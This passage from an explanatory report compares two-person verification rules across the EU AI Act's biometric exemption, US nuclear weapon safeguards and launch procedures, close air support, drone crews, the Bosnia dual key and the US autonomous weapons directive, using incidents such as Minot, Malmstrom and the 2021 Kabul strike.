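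The exemption affects the large EU databases, some of which have their own human checks. Eurodac holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers and irregular migrants, and rules from 2024 add their faces. Under those rules, a fingerprint expert in the country that requested the search checks the results, and a trained expert checks them when the comparison uses the face alone. The Entry/Exit System records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU, usually in front of a border officer.

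The position changes if police search one of these databases with a security camera picture, because the person pictured took no part in the identification. The Entry/Exit System allows such searches for serious crimes, after a separate office has verified that the legal conditions are met. Like the judge, that office decides whether the search is allowed and does not check whether the match is right.

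The Prüm II Regulation of 2024 comes closer to Article 14(5). It lets police forces in one EU country search the DNA profiles, fingerprints and facial images held by another. A qualified member of staff in the requesting country must confirm a match before the other country sends a name and other core details. The human check comes at the right moment, but the regulation requires only one person to make it.

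The safer reading is that Prüm II and the AI Act's two-person requirement both apply, so that one trained person confirms the match to obtain the name and a second must also confirm it before the police act. Prüm II could arguably be treated as an EU law under which a second reviewer is disproportionate, since lawmakers adopted it in March 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and could have known about the two-person requirement. But requiring one confirmation before an exchange of data is not the same as deciding that two would be excessive before an arrest.

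Article 111 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gave AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases until the end of 2030 to comply, if they were in use before August 2027. Many national police systems have until August 2030 under the transition rule for public authorities.

### What a national law would have to decide

National debates about police face recognition have mostly been about when police may search. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, including Pride marches. The same year, Sweden's government proposed allowing police to use live face recognition under Article 5. Such laws do not in themselves lift the two-person requirement. A country could permit live recognition in every case Article 5 allows and still require two reviewers.

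If a country does nothing to adopt the exemption, the requirement applies in full to new systems from December 2027. A country may also go further than the Act, because Articles 5 and 26(10) both allow stricter national laws on police use. Its parliament could, for example, require two reviewers for every search that might lead to an arrest and bar each from seeing the other's answer.

A country could use the exemption only in part, by letting an officer act on a live alert after one check and requiring the second while the officer keeps the person in view. Article 5 similarly lets police begin an urgent search and request authorisation within a day. A partial exemption would protect people less than requiring both checks first, because the officer might already have stopped the wrong person, but the second reviewer could still prevent an arrest.

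### Urgency, staffing and the cost of a false match

Urgency is the best argument for the exemption. If a biometric system at a station matches a man's face to that of someone suspected of planning an attack, he may leave before a second person checks the match. A small border post at night may have only one officer with the right training. Recital 73 allows the second reviewer to work for another organisation, so the post could send its pictures to a central office, but this helps only if the office answers quickly.

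The extra working hours are a weaker argument, at least for live use. The London deployments described earlier led to 962 arrests in a year. Even if there were three thousand alerts, a second reviewer who spent a minute on each would need only 50 hours a year. Having someone available at the right moment is the greater burden. Searches of recorded images could take much longer, because the reviewers may have to check a list of candidates.

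A second reviewer may also reject correct matches, so whether adding one is worthwhile depends on how many alerts are false. The next table applies the invented rates used earlier to 1,000 alerts. Each reviewer confirms 20% of false matches and 90% of true ones, and the reviewers make their errors independently. The first case, with 1% of alerts false, resembles the recent London figures, and the second, with 90% false, resembles those from South Wales up to 2023.

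| Alerts that are false | Reviewers | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | One | 2 | 891 |
| 10 of 1,000 | Two | 0.4 | 802 |
| 900 of 1,000 | One | 180 | 90 |
| 900 of 1,000 | Two | 36 | 81 |

In the first case, the second reviewer prevents between one and two mistakes and loses 89 correct matches. In the second, the reviewer prevents 144 mistakes and loses nine correct matches. A police force with very few false alerts therefore has a reasonable argument that requiring two reviewers is disproportionate, while a force with many has almost no such argument. In both cases, the benefit shrinks if the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first. A legislature that took proportionality seriously would ask for these figures before granting an exemption, and might limit it to systems whose share of false alerts stays below a set limit.

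But the numbers don't reflect how serious each mistake is. Recital 73 justifies the two-person requirement by the significant consequences of an incorrect match, and these are usually worse in the exempted fields, so it is odd to relax the rule there. A sports club that misidentifies a supporter can ban him from its games, while the police can lock him up. An asylum office that mistakes an applicant for somebody else may disbelieve his account and send him back to a country where he is in danger.

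Governments can answer that these authorities have safeguards which private companies lack, but those safeguards mostly help after the mistake. A suspect can have a lawyer, and the police must bring him before a judge if they want to keep him in custody. By the time the judge releases him, he may already have spent a night in a cell. A recent arrival who doesn't know the language may struggle to challenge a match at all.

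Critics also worry about who would suffer from mistaken matches. *Cop out*, a report on the Act's security exemptions by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, points to evidence of racism in European policing and warns that AI will compound the dangers refugees already face from border surveillance. It cites a 2018 study of criminal justice in 12 EU countries that found disparities between ethnic and national groups at some stages. This evidence concerns policing in general and does not show that a second reviewer would reduce the disparities. Two officers from the same force may share the same prejudices. But the evidence does give a legislature a reason to check which groups the false alerts affect before deciding that one reviewer is enough.

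On balance, there is a good case for a narrow exemption in real emergencies but a weak one for a general exemption, because most recorded searches are not urgent. The non-urgent searches include the initial identification of an unknown suspect, for which the police don't need a court's permission either.

### Military, defence and national security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the whole Act if they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike the exemption in Article 14(5), this exclusion does not depend on national law finding two-person verification disproportionate. An army that uses face recognition to find an enemy commander therefore needs no second reviewer, logs or human oversight under the Act.

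The exclusion applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it can cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The word "exclusively" limits it. Cameras that an army uses only to protect a base from attack fall outside the Act. If the army also passes matches to the civilian police for ordinary theft investigations, the Act applies to that use because it serves a law enforcement purpose.

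Several governments wanted the law to exclude national security explicitly. In their comments of November 2021, the Netherlands asked for this because national security is the sole responsibility of member states. France reported that the Commission considered national security outside the law's scope by nature, but that several institutions feared the EU's Court of Justice would disagree unless the text was explicit. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to examine whether the EU had the power to regulate such areas.

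The position ministers adopted in December 2022 contained an explicit exclusion. Negotiators later aligned the wording on scope with two other recent EU laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act, and kept the Council's version of the accompanying recital (Council of the European Union, 2024).

The boundary between national security and policing is uncertain, especially for terrorism, which is both a threat to national security and a crime. The Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about communications data, that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by stating that a measure protects national security. If a police counter-terrorism unit also used its face recognition system to investigate robberies, it would be hard to argue that the system served only national security. The unit would then need two people to verify matches in the robbery cases, unless national law had lifted the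 requirement.

### Who remains fully bound

EU countries cannot use the exemption to excuse a private company from two-person verification when it acts for its own purposes. Shops, stadiums, theme parks and broadcasters will need two reviewers in every EU country once the rule applies to their systems. Public bodies outside the four fields will also need them unless they are acting for the police. Examples include a hospital looking for a patient who has wandered off or a transport company looking for a fare dodger.

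Police, border and asylum authorities must also follow the two-person requirement unless national or EU law has lifted it for them. Even an exempt police force may need a second reviewer when it is not enforcing the law. For example, if a man with dementia goes missing and nobody suspects a crime, the search for him does not obviously fit the Act's definition of law enforcement, which concerns criminal offences and threats to public security. But Articles 5 and 26(10) both treat the search for a missing person as something police may do for law enforcement purposes, so a court would probably apply the exemption.

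## How the two-person rule works for nuclear weapons

The two-person rule covers routine work on nuclear weapons as well as their launch. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies it to any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise.

Each service adds its own details. The US Air Force used to publish them in Instruction 91-104, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). In 2020 it merged that document into a broader instruction on nuclear weapons safety, which it amended in April 2022.

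### Who can be on the team

A commander must authorize each member of a two-person team. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction, a supervisor then verifies that each of them:

- holds a current certificate of personal reliability
- knows the nuclear safety and security requirements of the task
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure
- has completed the required training
- has been assigned to the task

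A guard with a spotless record can't serve as the second person while a technician replaces a missile part, because he would not recognise a wrong step. Either team member who sees a wrong step must act immediately to prevent or stop it.

Some qualified people may not serve on a team together, and others may not serve at all. Two people who hold only interim certificates cannot form a team. Someone who controls entry to an area cannot form a team with someone inside it. The Air Force also excludes anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, which describes how someone might defeat the protections on a nuclear weapon. More knowledge usually makes someone a better checker, but knowing a weapon's weaknesses also makes a person more dangerous near it.

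The certificate of reliability comes from the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which covers everyone who handles nuclear weapons, controls access to them, or has access to sealed authenticators, the coded cards crews use to check a launch order. Before certifying someone, officials look into their background and medical history and interview them. Officials can suspend certification later, for instance because of heavy drinking or a medicine that affects judgement, and colleagues have to report such problems. The Department of Energy, which builds and dismantles the weapons, runs a similar Human Reliability Program for its workers.

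Screening matters because the two-person rule cannot stop two people who conspire. Suppose one person in 1,000 would sabotage a weapon given the chance. If pairs formed at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two saboteurs. But conspirators would try to get on the same shift, so the real risk could be much higher. Screening lowers the risk by removing some potential saboteurs before they can find a partner.

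### No-lone zones

A no-lone zone is an area where the two-person rule applies during any operation or task. The Air Force marks these zones at their internal entrances but forbids exterior signs, which would help an intruder find the zones.

One of the two people may briefly go out of sight if the task makes constant observation unsafe or physically impossible. If more than two people are present, one of them may use a lavatory inside the zone, as long as the others know where he is and he cannot reach the weapon from there. A brief lapse is not a violation if nobody had the opportunity to do anything wrong.

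An unqualified person may enter only to do a specific task, and only when escorted by a two-person team. For example, if an electrician without a certificate has to repair a light, at least three people go in.

Locks and seals protect the most sensitive parts when no team is there. One approved method is to keep the parts in a reinforced vault behind two padlocks that no one can open alone, with motion detectors that report to a post staffed around the clock. Another is to fit the parts with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. A seal cannot stop a saboteur, but it can keep a part he has tampered with from going back into service unnoticed. The 2013 instruction allowed only two-person teams to install seals and barred the people who stored the seals from installing them.

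### Zone coverage and person-to-person coverage

The US Department of Energy has to protect nuclear weapons while workers have them open on a bench. Its *Nuclear Explosive Safety Manual* (2009) distinguished two forms of the two-person rule according to how exposed the weapon was.

Zone coverage required a qualified team in the area, with each member positioned to detect a wrong act and respond. Zone coverage was enough when the weapon's design or a closed container prevented one person from quickly doing something dangerous.

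Person-to-person coverage applied to weapons particularly vulnerable to a mistake or a deliberate act, such as one whose conventional high explosive was exposed. Nobody could be alone within about six feet of such a weapon. During work on it, both members of the team had to stay close, watch every operation and make sure it was authorized and done correctly. Someone read each step of the procedure aloud, a worker performed it, and the team recorded that it was complete before going on. If the two workers could not step away from the weapon to read the steps, a third person had to read to them.

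If the written instruction is to remove a cover and the worker reaches for a cable, the second person can see the mismatch without knowing more about the weapon than the worker does. Because the second person watches the work as it happens, he can also prevent a mistake instead of finding it afterwards.

The US Department of Energy cancelled this manual in 2015. Its order *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), approved in August, still requires the two-person concept and annual training in the concept's purpose.

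### Exceptions

Air Force personnel may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon. If a fire breaks out in a vault and only one airman is close enough to fight it, he does not have to wait for a partner. War plan exercises do not count as emergencies.

Even in an emergency, the US Department of Defense forbids anyone to use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, or to hand one to an ally's forces before an order permits it. A crew may jettison a weapon in an emergency, but must follow the plans for the area.

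Safety rules for particular weapon systems can also permit exceptions. An older version of the US Department of Defense rule gave alert flying as its example. Once a single-seat fighter takes off with a nuclear bomb, the pilot is alone with it, so reliability screening and coded locks have to replace the second person who would be present on the ground. The Air Force forbids pilots with only an interim certificate from flying such an aircraft.

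A third exception covers maintenance at the control centres for land-based missiles. The Air Force lets one qualified person watch a certain door alone if the crew has removed all the critical components and secured the entrance with two combination locks. Nobody may know both combinations, so in effect this split knowledge replaces the second watcher. The maintenance team may also have to put a numbered seal on the door and confirm the number with someone off-site.

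### Launching a Minuteman missile

The United States keeps Minuteman III missiles in underground silos. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, each with a crew of two officers.

A launch order reaches the crews as a short coded message. Both officers in a crew copy and decode it, and then open a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. The safe holds the launch keys and a sealed authenticator card. The officers break the seal and compare the code on the card with the code in the message. If the codes match and both officers agree that they do, the order is authentic.

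The crew still cannot launch with the contents of the safe alone. They must also unlock the missiles by entering a code that they receive with the launch order. The Department of Defense calls a system that requires such a code a positive enable system.

The officers turn their keys together at the time given in the order. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. An officer who overpowered his colleague and took the second key would still need someone else to turn it. Wellerstein quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser describing the same arrangement for the Titan II, an older missile.

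The turned keys count as one "vote" to launch. A crew in another control centre must normally cast a second, so at least four officers take part. Former launch officers have also described a fallback in case only one centre survives a war. A single vote starts a timer, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another crew sends a command to stop them.

The second vote makes an unauthorized launch much harder, but the system also prevents a few officers from blocking an authorized one. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of US launch procedures, pointed out that even if three of the five crews refused, the other two could still launch all the squadron's missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that each crew independently had a 10% chance of refusing a genuine order. If two particular crews had to vote, the launch would fail 19% of the time. Because any two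 of the five are enough, it would fail less than 0.05% of the time.

Either officer in a crew can stop the crew's vote by refusing to turn a key, but his refusal may not prevent the squadron from launching. This is intentional. The US Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires protection against "denial of authorized use" as well as against deliberate unauthorized use.

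### Submarines and coded locks

The Navy divides the task among more people on a submarine, because a submarine on patrol has no second crew nearby to cast a vote. Officers authenticate the launch order against a sealed code from a locked safe. The captain and the executive officer, the second in command, must both agree that the order is valid. The captain then needs a key to permit the launch, and the weapons officer needs a firing trigger that he keeps in a separate safe. Other sailors have to prepare the missiles and bring the submarine to the right depth.

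A submarine captain's key is kept in a safe that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. With this safeguard, which the Navy added in the 1990s, even the whole crew acting together could not launch without the combination. Before then, a captain and enough of his crew could in principle have launched without any code from outside, so the procedure relied on the number of people who would have to join a conspiracy.

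Coded locks were first used on American nuclear weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe. In 1960, a group of US legislators and advisers found allied aircraft there loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American soldier. Harold Agnew, a physicist in the group, doubted that one young man with a rifle could stop a pilot who decided to take off. He promoted an electrical lock that would keep a bomb from detonating until someone entered a code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks, later called permissive action links, for weapons in Europe.

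The Department of Defense manual describes several modern controls of this kind. Bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers need a code before their arming circuits will work. Some warheads have a command that disables critical components, and some can detect tampering and disable themselves.

A code protects a weapon only if the people near the weapon do not know the code. Blair claimed that for years the Air Force set the Minuteman unlock code to a row of zeros, which every crew knew, because commanders feared that a real code would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the code could not stop crews from launching without authorization, and the safeguard was still the number of officers who had to cooperate.

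### Two governments and the Thor missiles

Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. A British officer used one key in the launch sequence, and an American officer used another to arm the warhead. The two governments had agreed to decide jointly on any launch.

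The two officers on a Minuteman crew serve the same government, and either could do the other's job. The British and American keyholders for Thor missiles were not interchangeable, because each represented a country with the right to refuse. Two British officers could not have launched an armed missile on their own. The arrangement protected Britain from an American decision to fire from British soil, and the United States from a British decision to use American warheads.

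The Thor keys were physical objects, so the American veto depended partly on nobody taking the American officer's key by force. Coded locks later reduced that risk for other weapons in Europe.

American bombs for allied aircraft are still subject to a form of joint control. According to the Department of Defense manual, the American unit that guards the bombs keeps custody until a valid order permits it to release them. Citizens of the host country may serve on a two-person team if their government screens them to an equivalent standard. In some cases, an American must always be present until the authorized release.

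### Authentic orders and the president's authority

All these procedures check that an order is authentic and prevent anyone from carrying it out alone, but they do not check whether the order is wise. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls the president the "sole authority" for the use of US nuclear weapons. To give an order, the president identifies himself to senior officers with a code from a card he carries. They confirm his identity and send the order to the crews. He would normally consult advisers first, but he does not need their agreement.

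The two-person rule therefore applies at every level below the president, who may decide alone to use nuclear weapons. A technician, for example, may not be alone with a warhead.

Major Harold Hering raised this problem in 1973, while training to be a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and told him launch officers did not need to know this to do their job. A board later recommended his discharge, and he lost his appeal.

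The Air Force's reason was that an enemy might doubt the United States would retaliate at all if every crew first had to satisfy itself about the president's state of mind. Unelected officers would also be able to veto an elected president's order based on whatever they could learn in a bunker. These reasons explain why Hering was the wrong person to check the president's state of mind, but not why nobody else should check it.

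Hering's question soon became a practical concern. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, later said that in the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, he had told military commanders to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House, though he had no clear legal power to block one.

Officers may refuse an illegal order, and in 2017 General John Hyten, then in charge of US nuclear forces, said publicly that he would tell a president if an order was illegal. This offers some protection against a sudden, unprovoked attack. It offers less against an order that is legal but reckless, and a launch officer underground has almost no information to help tell the difference.

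In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a check on the US president's power to order the first use of nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense would have to certify that the order was authentic, and the attorney general that it was legal. The usual objection is that this could take too long, since a missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour and one from a submarine sooner. That objection is serious when the president believes an attack is under way, but much less convincing for a first strike that the president could order either today or next week.

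A false warning is a different problem, because the president may be acting sensibly on bad information. In November 1979, computers at the US air defence headquarters displayed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked a different source of information, the radars and satellites themselves, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. If the president had ordered a launch before then, the order would have been genuine, and every crew would have correctly found that the codes matched.

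### Failures at Minot and Malmstrom

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber instead of unarmed ones meant for transport to a base in Louisiana. The bomber stood at Minot overnight and flew the next day. About 36 hours passed before ground staff in Louisiana realised it was carrying nuclear warheads, and in that time nobody guarded them as nuclear weapons.

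Several people could have discovered the mistake. The airmen who collected the missiles and those who moved and loaded them should all have checked what was inside. A member of the flight crew inspected the missiles before take-off, but only those under the other wing, which were unarmed. Each person assumed that someone else had made sure the missiles were harmless. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that adding people to a safety system can encourage this kind of assumption.

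Nobody applied the two-person rule at Minot. The airmen did not set up a no-lone zone around the bomber because they did not know it needed one. The rule exists to remove the opportunity to tamper with warheads, and that opportunity lasted a day and a half, although no evidence emerged that anyone took it. Having two people present during loading would not have been enough if both had the same false belief about the missiles.

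The Air Force's response fits this explanation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it relieved four senior officers of command and withdrew one bomb wing's certification for its wartime mission. It also stopped storing nuclear and non-nuclear weapons in the same structure and began putting placards on the non-nuclear ones. The last two changes make it easier to see whether a weapon is nuclear, without adding another checker.

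A smaller incident at Minot in July 2008 comes closer to a failure of the rule itself. Three missile officers fell asleep while they were responsible for a device containing launch codes. The rule requires only two people, but none of the three could have detected or stopped an unauthorized act while asleep. That left a locked container as the only real protection. The Air Force said that the device had stayed inside it and that the codes were already out of date.

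In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Some had shared answers by text message, and others had known but not reported it. Investigators implicated around 90 officers, and the Air Force removed nine commanders. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted.

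The two-person rule did not fail directly in this case. Two officers continued to staff each control centre, and there was no sign that anyone had been alone with a weapon or tried to launch one. But the rule also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice a mistake, and the Air Force used the tests as part of its evidence for that knowledge. Many of those who cheated could probably have passed honestly, and crews also had to show their skills in a simulator, so it is unclear how far their competence had suffered.

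The scandal also exposed a weakness in relying on colleagues to report each other. The officers who shared answers or kept quiet about it were the same people the Air Force trusted to report an unreliable crewmate. The Air Force later made the monthly tests pass/fail, which removed the reason to cheat for a perfect score.

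## Who must agree before a conventional weapon is released

The US armed forces have no general two-person rule for conventional weapons. A rifleman or a fighter pilot may fire alone if the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, allow it. The US Army does require two people to open stores of its most sensitive conventional arms, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles, but this rule is meant to prevent theft and does not govern who later fires the missiles.

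The number of people who must agree depends on the kind of attack. Strikes close to friendly troops follow one of the stricter procedures, because a pilot several kilometres up can easily mistake one side for the other.

### An air strike in support of ground troops

Close air support is an attack by aircraft on enemy forces near friendly troops. *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for close air support, divides the work among a ground commander, a controller and an aircrew.

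Suppose a platoon comes under fire from a farmhouse. The commander on the ground decides to request an airstrike on it and is responsible for that decision. A joint terminal attack controller, who is trained to direct aircraft from the ground, radios the pilot a standard nine-line briefing that includes the target's location, elevation and description, and the position of the nearest friendly troops. The pilot reads back the most important figures so that the controller can catch mistakes.

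The controller then usually guides the pilot's eyes to the farmhouse, starting with something large, such as a bend in the river. When the pilot reports that he is beginning his attack run, the controller says "cleared hot", which permits the pilot to release a weapon on that run. Either of them can still call off the attack. If the bomb might hurt the platoon, the commander must agree to that risk, and the controller passes the commander's initials to the pilot.

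The pilot may not attack without the controller's clearance, and the controller cannot release the bomb, so this is a form of dual authorization. But it relies on discipline, because nothing in the aircraft stops the pilot from releasing a conventional bomb without clearance. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, has a coded lock.

How much the controller must see depends on the type of control. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, a controller using Type 1 must see both the aircraft and the target throughout the attack, while one using Type 2 needs to see only one of them. In both types, he clears each attack run separately. In Type 3, he can clear a pilot for several attacks within set limits, such as any enemy vehicle on a certain stretch of road, without watching each one.

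Type 1 control comes closest to two independent checks, because the controller looks at the target from the ground and the pilot looks at it from the air. However, many controllers carry a screen that shows video from the aircraft's camera, and a controller who relies on it is judging the same picture as the pilot. If the bomb steers itself to a set of coordinates, the pilot may not need to see the target.

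In December 2001, an American controller in Afghanistan worked out a target's coordinates with a satellite navigation device and then changed its battery. When the device restarted, it displayed its own position, and he passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. Reading the coordinates back could not have prevented this, because the crew had correctly received what the controller sent.

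In June 2014, also in Afghanistan, a B-1 bomber killed five American soldiers and an Afghan soldier during a night battle. The Americans wore infrared strobe lights to mark themselves as friendly. The crew looked for strobes around some muzzle flashes, saw none and told the controller, and the team concluded that the men firing were the enemy. The controller and the crew shared what they knew but still reached the wrong conclusion, because neither realised that the bomber's targeting camera could not detect that kind of strobe.

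US forces define who is qualified to clear an attack, whereas Article 14(5) leaves open who is qualified to verify a biometric match. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets minimum standards for training and certifying controllers. They must direct practice attacks to qualify and keep directing them to stay current.

### Positive identification

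Troops normally need positive identification of a target before attacking it. The card that US forces carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined this as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Troops without that certainty had to ask the next higher commander for a decision.

This definition sets a standard of evidence but doesn't say how many people must meet it. One soldier can positively identify a man who is shooting at him, and he doesn't need the man's name, because the shooting makes the man a target. A reviewer of a face match has a harder task in this respect, because he must determine who the person is from a picture that may not show the person doing anything wrong.

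Identification is much less certain when the target's behaviour is ambiguous. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Kabul, US forces followed a Toyota for about eight hours because they believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack. They then launched a drone strike that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation.

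Several people had watched the car through the day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Analysts had started from intelligence about a white Toyota, so they read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. One of his recommendations was that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the team's assumptions.

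People also misidentify targets when no drones or software are involved. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, but acknowledges in his title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, that such judgment can fail badly. He draws on a firefight he fought in as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2009.

### The division of work in a drone crew

Two people usually operate an armed American drone such as the Reaper. The pilot flies it and fires the weapons. The sensor operator controls the cameras and, if the missile is laser-guided, keeps the laser on the target until impact. A mission intelligence coordinator passes information between the crew and others, and analysts at another base may watch the same video.

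A laser-guided missile needs both crew members because it will probably miss if the sensor operator moves the laser off the target. This resembles the two launch keys of a Minuteman crew, but the laser-guided missile needs two people because of how it finds its target, and the arrangement was not designed to prevent unauthorized attacks. The crew also has no second source of evidence, since both members look at the same pictures.

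An attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010 showed how a warning can be lost as it passes from person to person. A Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles that seemed to be approaching an American special forces team. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children among the passengers. The crew disputed this, and the team on the ground was told there were adolescents instead. The ground commander, who could not see the video, approved a helicopter attack that killed as many as 23 civilians.

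Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the US military, found that the Predator crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. The analysts in Florida had noticed an important reason for doubt, but they had no power to stop the strike and could not speak directly to the commander who decided. If the procedure had required their confirmation, as Article 14(5) requires a second reviewer's, the attack would have had to wait until somebody resolved their doubt.

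### The dual key in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the United Nations (UN) and NATO both had to consent to air attacks. The UN had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground, and NATO had the aircraft. In June 1993 the UN Security Council authorised air power in support of the peacekeepers, who had orders to deter attacks on six "safe areas", including the town of Srebrenica.

The *Srebrenica Report* (1999) is the United Nations' own account of how that policy failed. Under an arrangement known as the dual key, the UN and NATO each had to approve an attack through their own chain of command. NATO's commander for southern Europe held its key. The UN secretary-general at first kept the decision himself, but early in 1994 he delegated authority over close air support to Yasushi Akashi, his representative in the region.

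NATO planned three levels of air strikes, from strikes on targets that directly obstructed the UN's work to strikes on targets outside the besieged areas. According to the United Nations, the two organisations began to disagree about these arrangements almost immediately.

The keyholders had a different decision to make from the controller and pilot in a close air support mission. Akashi had to decide whether bombing a tank would help the peacekeeping mission or endanger it, and did not study pictures to check that NATO had found the right one. His role was closer to that of the British and American keyholders for the Thor missiles.

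The dual key did prevent some attacks. In April 1994 NATO wanted to bomb Bosnian Serb forces around the town of Gorazde, and Akashi refused because he was negotiating their withdrawal. Most of them then pulled back. His refusal may have avoided an unnecessary escalation, or the Serbs may have withdrawn only because they expected NATO to bomb them if they stayed.

Akashi had good reason to fear for the peacekeepers. In May 1995 the UN and NATO agreed to strikes on ammunition depots near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters, and Serb forces responded by taking more than 300 UN personnel hostage. NATO's pilots were less likely to be taken hostage than peacekeepers at isolated posts, which is an argument for giving the UN a separate say.

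Requiring agreement caused delays. In March 1994, French peacekeepers near Bihac came under fire and asked for air support. Approval took several hours, and by then the aircraft overhead no longer had a target.

The worst failure came at Srebrenica in July 1995. According to the United Nations account, Dutch peacekeepers requested close air support on 6 July as Serb forces attacked, but their superiors discouraged the request. Further requests over the next few days were also unsuccessful. On the afternoon of 11 July, two NATO aircraft bombed Serb vehicles. The Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured, and the air attacks stopped. The town fell that day, and Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

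According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), participants in a 2015 conference on Srebrenica, including former officials and commanders, agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. But the need for two approvals explains only part of the delay. The request of 6 July stalled inside the UN, before NATO had anything to approve, and the UN could have hesitated just as long if it had controlled the aircraft alone. Joris Voorhoeve, then the Dutch defence minister, told the conference that air power could have deterred the Serbs, but that nobody systematically threatened to use it before August 1995.

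After Srebrenica, the UN and NATO still both had to agree to air strikes, but the UN moved its key from civilian officials to its military commanders, who could act quickly. It also withdrew peacekeepers from exposed positions, so the Serbs had fewer potential hostages. The risk of hostage-taking had been the UN's main reason for refusing strikes. When a shell killed dozens of people in a Sarajevo market in late August, the UN general Rupert Smith gave his consent, and NATO began a bombing campaign two days later.

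### US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires several senior officials to approve certain types of autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. These officials have no part in deciding on each use.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again before fielding, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

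The three officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, that trained operators can understand its controls, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its software or its intended targets requires a new review. Once the weapon is in service, commanders and operators are responsible for using it with appropriate care, and the three officials do not have to approve individual launches.

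Early laboratory work, known as the science and technology phase, needs no review, according to Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises as a significant loophole. It also cites a department spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

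The directive requires all these weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a number of people or require anyone to approve each target. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop", often used for a person who must approve each action, never appeared in department policy.

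The directive does not require the senior review for semi-autonomous weapons, which find, track and rank potential targets but leave an operator to select the ones they attack. It does not cover software that only analyses intelligence and is not part of a weapon system. So the type of system most like face recognition, in which a machine proposes and a person decides, gets less scrutiny under this policy than a fully autonomous weapon. This makes sense if the operator's decision is a real check, but the two types of weapon differ little in practice if the operator approves nearly everything.

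The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" in the adoption of AI to earlier administrations, which suggests that the senior reviews could become lighter, but it also requires rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable.

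Some members of Congress want to limit such changes. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

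### Human review of targets proposed by software

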